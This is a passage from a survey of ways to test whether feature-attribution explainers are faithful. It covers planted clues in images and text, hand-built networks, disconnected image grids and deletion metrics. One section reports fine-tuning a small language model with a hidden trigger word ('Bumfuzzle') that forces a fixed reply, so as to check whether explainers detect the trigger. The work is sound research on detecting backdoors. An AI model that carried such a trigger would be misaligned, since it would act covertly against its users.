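Accuracy depends only on which class the model picks, so it stays the same if a bird's plumage lowers the model's confidence from 99% to 97%, even though the plumage had some influence. Zhou and colleagues accept that other features may affect an imperfect model, but consider the effect small enough that nearly all the attribution should still fall on the clue.

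### Pasted objects and planted backgrounds

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, introduced an early benchmark that avoids having to decide how much attribution a clue should receive. They cut objects such as dogs and backpacks out of photographs and pasted them into scenes such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. They combined ten kinds of object with ten kinds of scene to make 100,000 images, then trained one network to classify the object and another to classify the scene.

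Removing the objects reduced the object network's accuracy from 91.1% to 9.7%, which is about chance. The scene network's accuracy rose slightly, from 94.0% to 95.5%. The objects therefore mattered much more to the first network than to the second, and Yang and Kim needed only this comparison for their main score. They used three:

- **Model contrast score:** the average attribution to the object's pixels in the object network, minus the average in the scene network.
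- **Input dependence rate:** how often the scene network's explanation gives the pasted object less attribution than the piece of scene it covers.
- **Input independence rate:** how often a region's attribution changes by less than 10% when a dog appears there that barely affects the network's output. Yang and Kim adjusted the dog's pixels until this was the case.

Grad-CAM had the best model contrast score of the feature attribution methods. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient did best on the other two scores. Guided backpropagation hardly distinguished networks that relied more on the dog from networks that relied less on it. On the third score, most methods other than Grad-CAM and the gradient gave the ineffective dog much more attribution in over 80% of images.

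That last result is the least convincing, because adjusting the dog until the output stays the same may produce pixels whose effects cancel out, like the good smell and bad taste in the beer review. An explainer that assigns relevance to such pixels could be faithful.

In a second experiment, Yang and Kim added dogs to only some kinds of scene. When dogs appeared only in bamboo forests, removing them lowered accuracy on that class from 97% to 78%. When dogs appeared in all ten kinds of scene, removing them lowered accuracy only from 95% to 93%. The first network clearly used the dog, but it could still recognize most of the bamboo forest images without it.

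Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) had the same problem in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*. They put every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest, and trained a network to tell the animals apart. The network classified 97% of backgrounds correctly with no animal in them. They took the correct explanation to be the whole background and nothing else, and used SSIM to compare it with the maps from 15 methods. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two, both variants of SmoothGrad, scored below 0.08.

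Adebayo and colleagues also compared each attribution map with a second standard, the background weighted by the same method's map of that background without the animal. All 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98, and they concluded that the methods could identify the planted background. But this standard compares a method with its own output. An edge detector would probably score well too, since it would outline a bamboo background the same way with or without a dog in front of it.

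Zhou and colleagues trained a model on this dataset and found that it could be highly accurate on the backgrounds alone, the animals alone, and both together. The 97% therefore shows that the background was sufficient, but not that the network ignored the animals. Reassigning the labels at random would have removed this doubt.

### How much attribution reaches the clue

For their own image tests, Zhou and colleagues chose pairs of bird species that are hard to tell apart and reassigned the labels with r = 0.5. They then altered the positive images in one of five ways: a watermark, a dimmed centre, blurred edges, a strip of shifted colour or a strip of random noise. They trained 100 networks, of which 70% exceeded 95% accuracy, and calculated the share of attribution inside the altered region F:

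Attr%(F) = Σ_{i in F} |sᵢ| / Σᵢ |sᵢ|

where sᵢ is the score of pixel i. This should be close to 100%. A map of random scores would get the region's share of the image, so 40% for a region that covers 40% of it.

None of the five explainers (the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and a gradient-based version of SHAP) consistently came close to 100%. SHAP did best, averaging 69% for regions covering 40% of the image. A network must rely more on the clue as its accuracy rises during training, but only SHAP with watermarks showed a clear matching rise in attribution.

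Zhou and colleagues also varied r, using Shapley values to work out how much credit the clue should get. They treated the clue and the rest of the image as two players and the model's accuracy as the winnings. For a perfect model, accuracy is 0.5 with neither player, 1 with the clue, at most r with the rest of the image, and 1 with both. The clue's Shapley value is then at least

½ × [(1 − 0.5) + (1 − r)] = ½ × (1.5 − r)

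The total to divide is 0.5, so the clue's share is at least 1.5 − r, or 70% when r = 0.8. SHAP's attribution to watermarks fell as r rose, as it should, but its attribution to the other clues didn't. This test is weaker than the one with random labels because it checks explanations of single predictions against a division of average accuracy.

### Word shortcuts in text classifiers

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted clues in short film reviews, long film reviews and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. They invented special words that don't occur in the original texts and inserted them into copies of some texts, whose labels then depended only on the inserted words. There were three kinds of shortcut:

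- A single word determines the label.
- One word determines the label, but only if a second special word is also present.
- Two special words are present, and their order determines the label.

They added these copies to the original data, which made each dataset 20% larger, and trained LSTM (a recurrent network) and BERT (a transformer from 2018) models on the result. Each of these models got at least 99.7% of new texts with a shortcut right, while models trained only on the original data got 50% right. On ordinary texts, the models trained with the added copies were on average at most 0.6 percentage points less accurate than those trained without them, so they had also learned the original task.

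The table shows precision, the share of the shortcut's words that an explainer ranked at the top (first place for a one-word shortcut, the first two places for a two-word shortcut). Each range covers the three datasets.

| Explainer | LSTM, one word | LSTM, two words | BERT, one word | BERT, two words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, by size | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.56 | 0.99 | 0.87–1.00 |
| Gradient, by average | 0.25–0.59 | 0.20–0.60 | 0.41 | 0.38–0.45 |
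| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.35–0.92 | 0.29–0.59 | 0.31–0.58 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.71–0.87 | 0.69–0.99 | 0.47–0.71 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered texts | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 |

The gradient for a word is a list of numbers, and the methods in the first two rows differ only in how they reduce that list to a single score. Using the list's overall magnitude worked almost perfectly on BERT. Averaging the list lets positive and negative entries cancel, and precision fell to about 0.4.

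The results for integrated gradients depended heavily on the baseline. Those above use a placeholder for an unknown or masked word as the baseline. With a baseline of zeros, the method had exactly the same precision on BERT as gradient times input.

The ranking of methods also differed between the models. Gradient times input found every one-word shortcut in the LSTMs but did poorly on BERT. Gradient size was the best method for BERT but typically found only one of the two words in the LSTMs. Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's skip connections make its gradients less noisy. They trained each model only once, but gaps this large are unlikely to be due to chance alone.

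The accuracy check is less conclusive for the second kind of shortcut. Every text in the special test set contains both words, so a model that used only the word tied to the label would also get 100%. Bastings and colleagues discouraged this by inserting one of the words alone into some training texts without changing their labels. Testing the models on texts with only one of the words would show whether their predictions depend on both.

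Zhou and colleagues planted an even simpler clue in beer reviews. They assigned the labels at random, then changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. An LSTM with attention reached over 97% accuracy, yet the articles, which made up 7.9% of the words, received only 8.6% of the attention. An LSTM mixes information from surrounding words into each position before attention is applied, so attention to an article's neighbour may pass on the article's information. A user looking at the weights would still miss the clue.

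They also trained the selector-predictor model of Lei and colleagues on these reviews, and it selected the articles almost perfectly. In a harder version, only the articles in one half of each review matched the label, and those in the other half were randomly set to all "a" or all "the". The model then selected some useless articles and missed some useful ones. This supports the second filter of Camburu and colleagues, which doesn't assume that every selected word matters.

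### Generated scenes

Computer-generated images let the experimenter control the whole scene without pasting in objects or changing labels. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) uses pictures of three to ten simple objects on a grey surface, paired with questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" The correct explanation is the object the question is about. Because several questions share an image, an explainer can't do well by always highlighting the most prominent object.

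The target model answered 98.2% of the 39,761 simple questions correctly. Arras and colleagues measured the share of attribution on the target object. They also measured the share on all objects together, since the grey surface contains no useful information. The averages below cover only the questions the model answered correctly.

| Explainer | On the target object | On any object | On the target, if it is large |
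|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.29 |

Of the attribution that guided backpropagation placed on objects, about four fifths (0.58 / 0.72) fell on the correct one. An edge detector would divide its attribution among all the objects, whatever the question. The maps from guided backpropagation must therefore depend on how the network processed the question, which counts against the suspicion that the method merely traces edges.

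The version of layer-wise relevance propagation that did best here uses only positive contributions in the hidden layers. According to *When Explanations Lie*, methods of this type lose information about the later layers. Arras and colleagues reply that the effect may dominate only in very deep networks, and theirs had 12 layers.

These are best-case results because Arras and colleagues tried several settings for each method and kept the one that scored highest on the benchmark. With a black baseline image, integrated gradients would have scored 0.27 instead of 0.71. For most methods, the best setting for this measure also squared the pixel scores, which increases the highest-scoring pixels' share of the total.

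The test assumes that the model relies mainly on the target object, which is reasonable but not certain. Arras and colleagues note that the model could infer an object's shape from its shadow, which they counted as background. To check this, they repeated the test with only colour questions, which can be answered only from the object itself. The scores of the best methods rose by at most 0.02, except for guided backpropagation, which rose from 0.58 to 0.64. Shadows therefore don't seem to have distorted the comparison much.

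### No explainer wins everywhere

| Explainer | Did well | Did badly |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Two of Yang and Kim's scores, and BERT when measured by size | Small objects in generated scenes, and two-word shortcuts in LSTMs |
| Grad-CAM | All of Yang and Kim's scores | Generated scenes |
| Guided backpropagation | Generated scenes | Pasted objects |
| Integrated gradients | Generated scenes, with a suitable baseline | Pasted dogs with no effect, and two-word shortcuts in BERT |

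Some of this disagreement is expected because the tests measure different things. Yang and Kim compared attributions to the same region across networks or images, so a coarse map could score well if it changed in the right direction. In the generated scenes, a coarse map scores lower when it extends past the edge of a small object. Details such as the baseline also changed some scores more than switching to another explainer would have.

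The best method for BERT may therefore not be the best for today's much larger language models. Bastings and colleagues warn that results may differ for models of other sizes and designs. Sarpong and Commey wrote in 2026 that evaluations on the same benchmarks reach incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful. Zhou and colleagues recommend testing the chosen explainer before using it on a real model, by training a similar model that is guaranteed to use a known feature and checking that the explainer highlights it.

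### Ways a faithful explainer can lose points

A model can also use the absence of a clue. If positive images have a watermark at the top and negative ones have a watermark at the bottom, the model can recognise a negative image from the empty space at the top, so a faithful map might highlight that space. Zhou and colleagues therefore count as relevant every region where any version of the clue could appear. They found that explainers often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. LIME, for instance, can delete a watermark but can't add a missing one.

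The watermarks of Zhou and colleagues consisted of "IMG" and four random digits. A network could detect them from the letters alone, and a faithful map would then leave out the digits. Their measure allows for this because it only requires the attribution to fall somewhere inside the watermark region, but a measure that requires the attribution to cover the whole clue would penalize the faithful map.

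Zhou and colleagues say that features outside the altered region can't contribute to the high accuracy. This is doubtful for some of their alterations. If the centre of an image is dark, someone may have dimmed it, or the bird may simply be black, and the brightness of the surroundings helps to tell which. The surroundings then work like a suppressor variable, so some of the attribution outside the region may be correct. This explanation is less plausible when the clue is a watermark.

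A network may use a different clue from the one researchers planted. This problem is well known for graph networks, whose inputs are nodes joined by links, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. In BA-Shapes, a common benchmark, researchers attach small house-shaped groups of nodes to a random graph and treat the whole house as the correct explanation, but a network might recognise the roof from only part of the house.

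Faber and colleagues pointed out such problems in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (2021) and used three other test datasets, called infection, community and saturation. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) describes several ways in which a planted explanation can mislead. The network may not rely on it, or may be a weak predictor that uses something else. On some benchmarks, trivial baselines such as choosing a random node or link can recover the planted explanation, so a good score is little evidence that an attribution method works.

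The same paper reports that graph explainers fail when the planted explanation is large. That may be a real weakness, but a network is also less likely to need every part of a large structure, so a faithful explainer could leave some parts out and get a low score.

*Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) reports that, on three graph datasets, scores based on the planted explanation correlated strongly with scores for whether an explanation was necessary and sufficient for the network's prediction. The latter scores depend on what the network does, so the planted explanations were probably close to what the networks relied on for those datasets. This may not hold for other datasets or networks, so it is safer to check what each trained network relies on, as the image and text studies did using accuracy.

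A bright watermark or an invented word stands out more than most real faults, so success on a planted clue may not carry over to real data. Yang and Kim concede this, but argue that a method that fails an easy test is also likely to fail harder ones. This makes failures more informative than successes. Zhou and colleagues varied how visible their clues were and found that only SHAP's attribution to watermarks rose consistently with visibility. That result is not very reassuring, because people most need an explainer when clues are subtle.

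### When nobody knows what to look for

In all these tests, the researchers know where the clue is, but a person checking a real model usually doesn't. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied the second situation in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They used knee X-rays, photographs of dog breeds, and hand X-rays from which the model had to estimate the patient's stage of bone development. In each dataset, they linked one class to a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background.

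To confirm that a model relied on the clue, they took clue-free images that the model had assigned to other classes, added the clue, and counted how often the model switched to the linked class. They treated a model as relying on the clue if this happened more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it happened less than 10% of the time for every clue and class. Unlike the accuracy argument, this check doesn't require random labels, but it doesn't show that the model ignores everything else.

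They then compared maps of tagged images with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. The first number in each cell is the SSIM for a model that relied on the tag, and the second is for a normal model.

| Explainer | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
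| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

When a model relied on the tag, the methods' maps were fairly close to the ideal, especially those from guided backpropagation, but the maps of normal models were often nearly as close. For dog breeds, the gradient's maps were even slightly closer when the model did not use the tag. Someone who saw such a map could easily and wrongly conclude that a normal model relied on the tag. The methods did even worse with blurred backgrounds, which none of them reliably revealed.

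Adebayo and colleagues also looked at images without the tag, which may be all an unsuspecting user has. They compared the maps of models that relied on the tag with those of normal models. The similarity was 0.32 to 0.42 for the first three methods and 0.64 to 0.75 for guided backpropagation. They concluded that the maps would not alert a user to the tag.

The numbers only weakly support this conclusion, since Adebayo and colleagues describe an SSIM of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity. However, two normal networks might differ just as much, and a user with only one model has nothing to compare it with. Even a perfectly faithful map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image. Adebayo and colleagues therefore advise users to test a suspected clue by explaining images that contain it, for the class they think it is linked to, but users can only do this if they already suspect the clue.

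Their user study is more direct evidence. They asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed model, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only one of the two groups knew about the possible clues. For models that relied on a clue, the median rating was 4 among people who saw only the model's predictions. With SmoothGrad maps, it was 3 in both groups.

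TCAV was the only method that led people to reject the faulty models, with a median of 2, and only in the group that knew about the clues. It measures how strongly a concept chosen by the user, such as a hospital tag, affects the predictions. The user has to think of the concept before TCAV can test it.

The 2020 study by Adebayo and colleagues, with 54 participants, suggests that noticing a fault doesn't always lead people to reject a model. Most participants who saw maps of a model that relied on the background said the maps didn't highlight the part of the image they had expected. But some still recommended the model, and the group's median ratings were 2 with the gradient, 2 with SmoothGrad and 3 with integrated gradients.

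## Tests on models whose workings are set by hand

A network trained on planted clues may learn something other than what its designers intended. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on images in which both the central objects and those near the edge were supposed to matter. It reached 100% accuracy but used only the objects near the edge. A benchmark based on the design of the data would have scored an attribution method higher for highlighting the central objects, even though the network ignored them.

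Researchers can avoid this problem by building the model themselves. They can write the formula it computes, set a network's weights by hand, or cut the connections from parts of the input to the output.

### Writing the formula

Researchers can misjudge a feature's relevance even in a linear formula. If a model contains the term 2x and x = 3, the coefficient is 2 but the term adds 6 to the output. Carmichael and Scheirer criticise two earlier studies for treating the coefficients as the correct answer for SHAP, which estimates contributions to the output.

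Their own test uses models that add up separate terms:

F(x) = Σⱼ fⱼ(features in Dⱼ) = Σⱼ Cⱼ

Dⱼ is the set of features that appear in term j, and Cⱼ is that term's contribution. For example, if F = x₁² + x₂x₃ and the input is (3, 2, 1), the first term contributes 9 and the second contributes 2.

Before comparing these numbers with an explainer's scores, Carmichael and Scheirer convert the scores to the same scale. SHAP measures contributions relative to an average input. If a term depends on only one feature, adding that feature changes the expected output by the same amount in every order, so its Shapley value is

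φᵢ = fᵢ(xᵢ) − E[fᵢ(xᵢ)]

If x₁² averages 1 over the data, SHAP should give x₁ a score of 8, and adding the average back gives 9. LIME fits its linear model to standardised features, so Carmichael and Scheirer divide each coefficient by the feature's standard deviation and multiply the result by the feature's value.

If a model includes the term x₂x₃, there are no separate correct scores for x₂ and x₃. Carmichael and Scheirer therefore add up the explainer's scores for features that share a term and compare the sum with the term's contribution. If the term contributes 2, scores of 1 and 1 count as perfect, but so do 100 and −98. They acknowledge that the comparison becomes uninformative if a single term contains all the features, and report a separate measure of how closely the explainer's features match the model's terms.

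They trained additive models on three tabular datasets and a reduced version of MNIST. Some of the models were generalized additive models (GAMs), which add up smooth curves, and others added up the outputs of small neural networks. The table shows the cosine distance between the true contributions and the explainer's, which is 0 if they are proportional and 1 if they are unrelated. SHAPR is a version of SHAP that estimates absent features from the ones present.

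| Data | Model | LIME | SHAP | SHAPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | GAM | 0.709 | 0.001 | 0.111 |
| | Networks | 0.182 | 0.001 | 0.209 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | GAM | 0.781 | 0.000 | – |
| | Networks | 0.062 | 0.001 | – |
| Loan repayment (FICO) | GAM | 0.949 | 0.003 | – |
| | Networks | 0.193 | 0.001 | – |
| Handwritten digits | Convolutional network | 0.253 | 0.049 | 0.175 |

SHAP's near-perfect scores are less impressive given that exact Shapley values always match the true contributions in this test once the averages are added back, including the sums for features that share a term. SHAP's errors can therefore come only from approximating the Shapley values or the averages.

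LIME can lose points even when its local linear fit is perfect. Near x₁ = 3, the straight line closest to x₁² is 6x₁ − 9. Multiplying the coefficient by the feature's value gives 18, twice the true contribution of 9, although 6 correctly describes the effect of a small change. SHAPR also estimates a different quantity when features are correlated, because it credits a feature for what its value implies about the others.

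Some of the errors would still mislead a user. One of the house-price networks used a feature based on the proportion of Black residents in a town. SHAP recovered this feature's effect fairly accurately, but LIME captured only its average contribution. Someone relying on LIME to check the network for discrimination could have missed how it used the feature.

Carmichael and Scheirer also generated 2,000 random formulas with up to 1,024 features. All the explainers did worse as the number of features and interactions grew. LIME failed to explain 61% of the formulas, and it appeared to improve with more features only because those it could explain were simpler.

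Chen and colleagues had used formulas in a weaker way to validate L2X, generating labels with them and then training a network on the data. In the XOR task, the label depended on the product of two of ten random features. In the "orange skin" task, it depended on the sum of the squares of four features. In the switch task, one feature determined which of two groups of four other features set the label. The right answer is clear in each case, provided the network learned the formula.

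### Writing the weights

Many explainers depend on a network's internals, which can't be worked out from the formula it computes. In *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, Hao (2020) set the weights of four small recurrent networks by hand. The simplest takes a string of a's and b's and determines whether there are more a's than b's.

An LSTM updates its memory c at each letter by keeping some of the old value and adding something new. "Gates", numbers between 0 and 1, control how much it keeps and adds. Hao fixed the gates at almost exactly 1, so that the network keeps everything:

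cₜ = cₜ₋₁ + gₜ, where gₜ is about 0.46 for "a" and −0.46 for "b"

The memory is then a counter. After "aab" it contains 0.46, and the score for "more a's" is tanh(0.46) ≈ 0.43. The score for the other answer is fixed at about 0.2, so the network correctly answers "more a's". Every letter moves the counter by the same amount, so Hao expected attribution scores of roughly equal size, positive for "a" and negative for "b".

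Gradient times input and integrated gradients met this expectation. The plain gradient gave every letter a score of zero because of how Hao combined its values. The network receives "a" as (1, 0) and "b" as (0, 1), and the derivatives with respect to the two numbers are equal and opposite, so they cancel when added. Using their overall size instead would have given every letter the same positive score.

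Layer-wise relevance propagation assigned zero relevance to every letter in an opening stretch with equal numbers of a's and b's. For "aba", it would credit only the last "a", because the counter is at zero just before it. Hao counts this as a failure, but the last "a" alone gives the same score as the whole string, so it is a minimal sufficient subset.

Another task was to detect whether a string contains "a" followed later by "b", or one of three similar patterns. Hao built two networks for it that classify every string correctly. One counts letters and patterns. The other stores only its current state and the last letter, and looks up the next state when it receives a new letter.

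To compare explainers, Hao repeatedly removed the letter each one scored highest until no pattern was left. On average, the best possible choices removed 42.7% of the letters and random choices removed 96.1%. Integrated gradients required removing 47.5% on the counting network, which is close to the best possible, but 94.9% on the state-based network, which is little better than random.

The state-based network is hard for gradient methods because earlier letters affect the result only through gates that are fully open or fully closed. A tiny change to such a letter has no effect, so its gradient is zero. Occlusion replaces one letter at a time with zeros, which made this network return to its starting state. Each score therefore reflected how the network would classify the rest of the string on its own.

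Hao also expected both a's in "aacb" to receive credit. On the counting network, occlusion gave them none, because either "a" is enough to complete the pattern with "b". Occlusion correctly measured the effect of removing one letter, so some of the failures Hao found depend on how one defines relevance.

Zhang and colleagues built a larger network by hand, with 17 layers and 675,033 parameters. It receives an image with patches of several colours on a dark grey background and decides which patch colour covers the most pixels. To recognise a colour, it first checks whether each of the red, green and blue values equals a particular whole number N:

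above(i, x) = ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1))

equals(N, x) = ReLU(above(N − 1, x) − above(N, x))

For whole numbers, the first function is 1 if x is greater than i and 0 otherwise. The second is therefore 1 only if x = N. The network adds the three results, subtracts 2 and applies another ReLU, which gives 1 only if all three values match. It then counts the matching pixels for each colour and converts the counts into class probabilities.

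Every pixel of the target colour raises the probability of its class by the same amount, and pixels of the competing colours lower it. Background pixels don't count towards any colour. Zhang and colleagues compared the explainers' attributions with this known relevance using the F1 score, which combines the share of attribution on relevant pixels with the share of the relevant area that the attribution covers. An explainer passed if it scored at least 0.5.

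| Explainer | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients and occlusion | With the true background colour as the baseline | With a black baseline |
| LIME | With image segments from two algorithms, SAM and Quickshift | With segments from a third, Felzenszwalb |
| DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks | When signs were ignored | When positive or negative scores were tested separately |
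| Grad-CAM | On pixels that raise the score, compared with a blurred version of the answer | – |

The background had red, green and blue values of 20 out of 255, so it was barely distinguishable from black. But black was not on the network's list of colours, and Zhang and colleagues could make the network respond erratically to any colour outside that list, as trained networks may do with unfamiliar inputs. With this feature switched on, replacing background pixels with black can change the output, and an explainer with a black baseline may correctly attribute that change to the background.

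Sarpong and Commey argue that an attribution has meaning only relative to choices such as the baseline. On this view, integrated gradients with a black baseline measures something different from what the test measures. This doesn't help users much, because nobody knows the right baseline for an ordinary photograph.

### Unit tests for explainers

Programmers use unit tests to check one small piece of behaviour at a time. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to explainers in *XAI-Units*. Most of their tests pair artificial data with a hand-built network that has one potentially troublesome behaviour. They also train ordinary networks on the same data for comparison.

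In the cancellation test, each numerical feature x has a partner c that can switch off its effect. For instance, a normal temperature may suggest that a patient is at low risk, unless the patient has just taken medicine that lowers fever. Suppose x adds 2 to the output on its own and c cancels it. Lee and colleagues define the correct attributions by removing the features in a fixed order:

- Removing c raises the output from 0 to 2, so c gets −2.
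- Removing x as well lowers it from 2 to 0, so x gets 2.

In the interaction test, c changes the weight on x. Suppose x = 2, and its weight is 3 if c is present and 1 if it isn't. With both present, the output is 6. Lee and colleagues remove x first, and the output drops to 0, so x gets an attribution of 6. Removing c then changes nothing, so c gets 0.

Shapley values average over both orders, which gives different answers:

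| Test | Feature | Answer in the unit test | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | x | 2 | 1 |
| | c | −2 | −1 |
| Interaction | x | 6 | 4 |
| | c | 0 | 2 |

An exact Shapley explainer would therefore fail both tests. The interaction test is especially questionable because its expected answer gives c no credit, even though removing c from the full input would reduce the output from 6 to 2.

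The results reflect these conventions. On the hand-built cancellation networks, a sampling estimate of Shapley values had a mean squared error of 0.055, and integrated gradients had an error of 0.175. Integrated gradients gave zero to both features in a cancelled pair. In the example, zeros would produce four times the squared error of exact Shapley values. At that ratio, the convention could explain about 0.044 of the Shapley estimate's 0.055. On the interaction networks, integrated gradients had no error and the Shapley estimate had an error of 0.073.

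Kernel SHAP estimates the same values as the sampling method, but its error on the cancellation networks was 0.470. The convention can't explain this gap, so poor approximation probably caused it.

Other tests have less debatable answers. In one, some features add the same amount to the score of every class, so they can't affect the class probabilities. DeepLIFT, which traces differences from a baseline input back through the layers, should give these features no credit. The version in Captum, a popular software library, gave them a lot. Lee and colleagues found that Captum applied a normalisation step to the wrong output, and when they corrected this, the error fell from 62.9 to 0. If nobody had known how the network worked, users could have mistaken the bug for odd behaviour by the model.

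Lee and colleagues' test for language models uses training instead of hand-set weights. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small transformer, to reply with a single Chinese character whenever a prompt contained the word "Bumfuzzle". They trained one version gently and another so aggressively that its accuracy on school maths problems fell to 8%. Both versions always responded to the trigger word.

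| Explainer | Attribution on the trigger, gentle version | Aggressive version |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting one token at a time | 0.078 | 1.000 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.057 | 0.669 |
| LIME | 0.018 | 0.367 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.013 | 0.135 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.006 | 0.040 |

In the gentle version, the explainers may have missed the trigger, or other words may have influenced how strongly the model preferred the Chinese character. Nobody set this model's weights by hand, so we can't tell which.

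### Cutting the connections

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, keep the weights of trained image networks but change how the layers are connected. They arrange four ImageNet photographs in a two-by-two grid, pass each one through the convolutional layers separately, and give each its own classifier. The class score for the top-left photograph then can't depend on any pixel in the other three.

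An ordinary grid test lacks this guarantee. In one of Rao and colleagues' examples, a network processed a whole grid containing two dogs of different breeds, and features of one dog increased the score for the other's breed, so an explainer that highlighted both dogs could have been right. After the photographs were disconnected, highlighting both was an error.

The score is the share of positive attribution that falls on the connected photograph:

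L = (positive attribution in the connected cell) / (positive attribution in the whole grid)

A perfect explainer scores 1, and one that spreads its attribution evenly scores ¼. Rao and colleagues put photographs of the same class in the top-left and bottom-right cells to detect explainers that highlight anything typical of the class, even if the network didn't use it.

Grad-CAM wrongly highlighted both photographs. It applies one weight per feature map to the whole grid, so if a map responds to dogs, it also highlights the disconnected dog. The randomization tests that Grad-CAM passed didn't reveal this fault.

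The gradient, guided backpropagation, gradient times input and integrated gradients were all nearly perfect. This was almost guaranteed, because the derivative with respect to a disconnected pixel is exactly zero. Occlusion also did well, because covering a disconnected photograph changes nothing. RISE did well on only about half of the grids. It covers random parts of the image and credits the pixels that remain visible when the score is high, so a disconnected pixel gets credit whenever it is visible along with important ones.

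This wiring gives a much stronger guarantee than a learned selector, which still reads the whole input. Because Rao and colleagues fix the boundaries in advance, no combination of changes to the disconnected photographs can affect the score. The pixels in those photographs have Shapley values of zero and can't belong to a minimal sufficient subset, so the test is fair under both notions of relevance.

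The guarantee covers only whole photographs. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know which pixels matter within the connected photograph, so an explainer could highlight the grass instead of the dog and still get a perfect score. The selector-predictor test is more detailed because it can distinguish between neighbouring words in an ordinary review.

### Are hand-built models a fair test?

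Hand-built models are usually simpler than trained ones, which may make an explainer look better than it is. Carmichael and Scheirer point out that typical neural networks have more interactions, and more complex interactions, than the models in their test. They conclude that an explainer that does badly on simple models shouldn't be expected to do well on complex ones. *AttributionLab* adds that a single failure refutes the claim that an explainer suits every network of a certain kind.

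This reply counters general claims of reliability, but it doesn't show that the explainer will fail on a particular trained network. A hand-built network can compute something simple in an unusual way. The colour detector responds fully to one exact shade and not at all to a shade one step away. Its response rises on one side of the target value and falls on the other, so its gradient is undefined at the target value, where the explainers have to use it. Trained networks rarely depend on such exact values.

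Lee and colleagues found direct evidence that hand-built networks can be harder to explain. In the cancellation test, integrated gradients had an error of 0.175 on the hand-built networks and 0.060 on the trained ones. They suspect that training spreads the cancellation over many units, so fewer gradients become zero. The comparison isn't exact, because the trained networks hadn't learned the task perfectly and the official answer may not fully describe them.

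Varying the weights while keeping the network's answers the same can show whether a failure comes from the particular weights chosen. Hao did this with the letter-counting network by changing how close the gates were to 1. The network classified every test string correctly at both settings. With the gates at about 0.999, layer-wise relevance propagation gave zero to opening stretches with equally many a's and b's in 22.0% of the strings, and with the gates even closer to 1, it did so in 99.8%. Most of these zeros were therefore due to the extreme gate values, and a trained network with less extreme gates might not produce them.

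## Tests that delete or change parts of the input

The tests in the earlier sections need a scrambled model, planted clues or a model built for the purpose. The most common alternative needs only the target model and an explainer. Researchers alter the features the explainer ranks highly and measure how the prediction changes. If the ranking is right, removing a few top features should make the prediction much worse, and keeping only those features should preserve it.

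### Scoring the change

Let s(x) be the model's score for its prediction on the full input x, and let R be the features that the explainer selects. DeYoung and colleagues defined two scores:

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

High comprehensiveness is good, because the prediction needed R. Low sufficiency is good, despite the name, because R alone nearly reproduced the prediction.

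Deletion and insertion curves test the whole ranking of features. For a deletion curve, the tester removes features one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked, and plots the model's score. If the ranking is faithful, the score should fall early, so a small area under the curve is good. For an insertion curve, the tester starts with an empty or blurred input and restores the highest-ranked features first. The score should then rise early, so a large area is good.

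The four-rule film-review model gives "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good." a score of 0.9. Suppose one explainer ranks the words by Shapley value, giving the order "good", "nice", "very". Another ranks the minimal sufficient subset first, giving "good", "very", "nice". Both rankings omit the other words because they never affect the score.

When R is the top two words, the first explainer picks "good" and "nice". Removing them leaves "very", which scores 0, so comprehensiveness is 0.9 − 0 = 0.9. The two words alone score 0.7, so sufficiency is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2. The second explainer picks "very" and "good". Removing them leaves "nice", which scores 0.7, so comprehensiveness is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2. The two words alone score 0.9, so sufficiency is a perfect 0. For the curves, the table gives the average score over the four steps from no words changed to all three.

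| Measure | good, nice, very | good, very, nice | Better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | **0.9** | 0.2 | high |
| Sufficiency | 0.2 | **0** | low |
| Deletion | **0.4** | 0.575 | low |
| Insertion | 0.55 | **0.6** | high |

The first explainer scores better on comprehensiveness and deletion, and the second scores better on sufficiency and insertion. Both describe the model correctly, so which one ranks higher depends on the measure the tester chooses.

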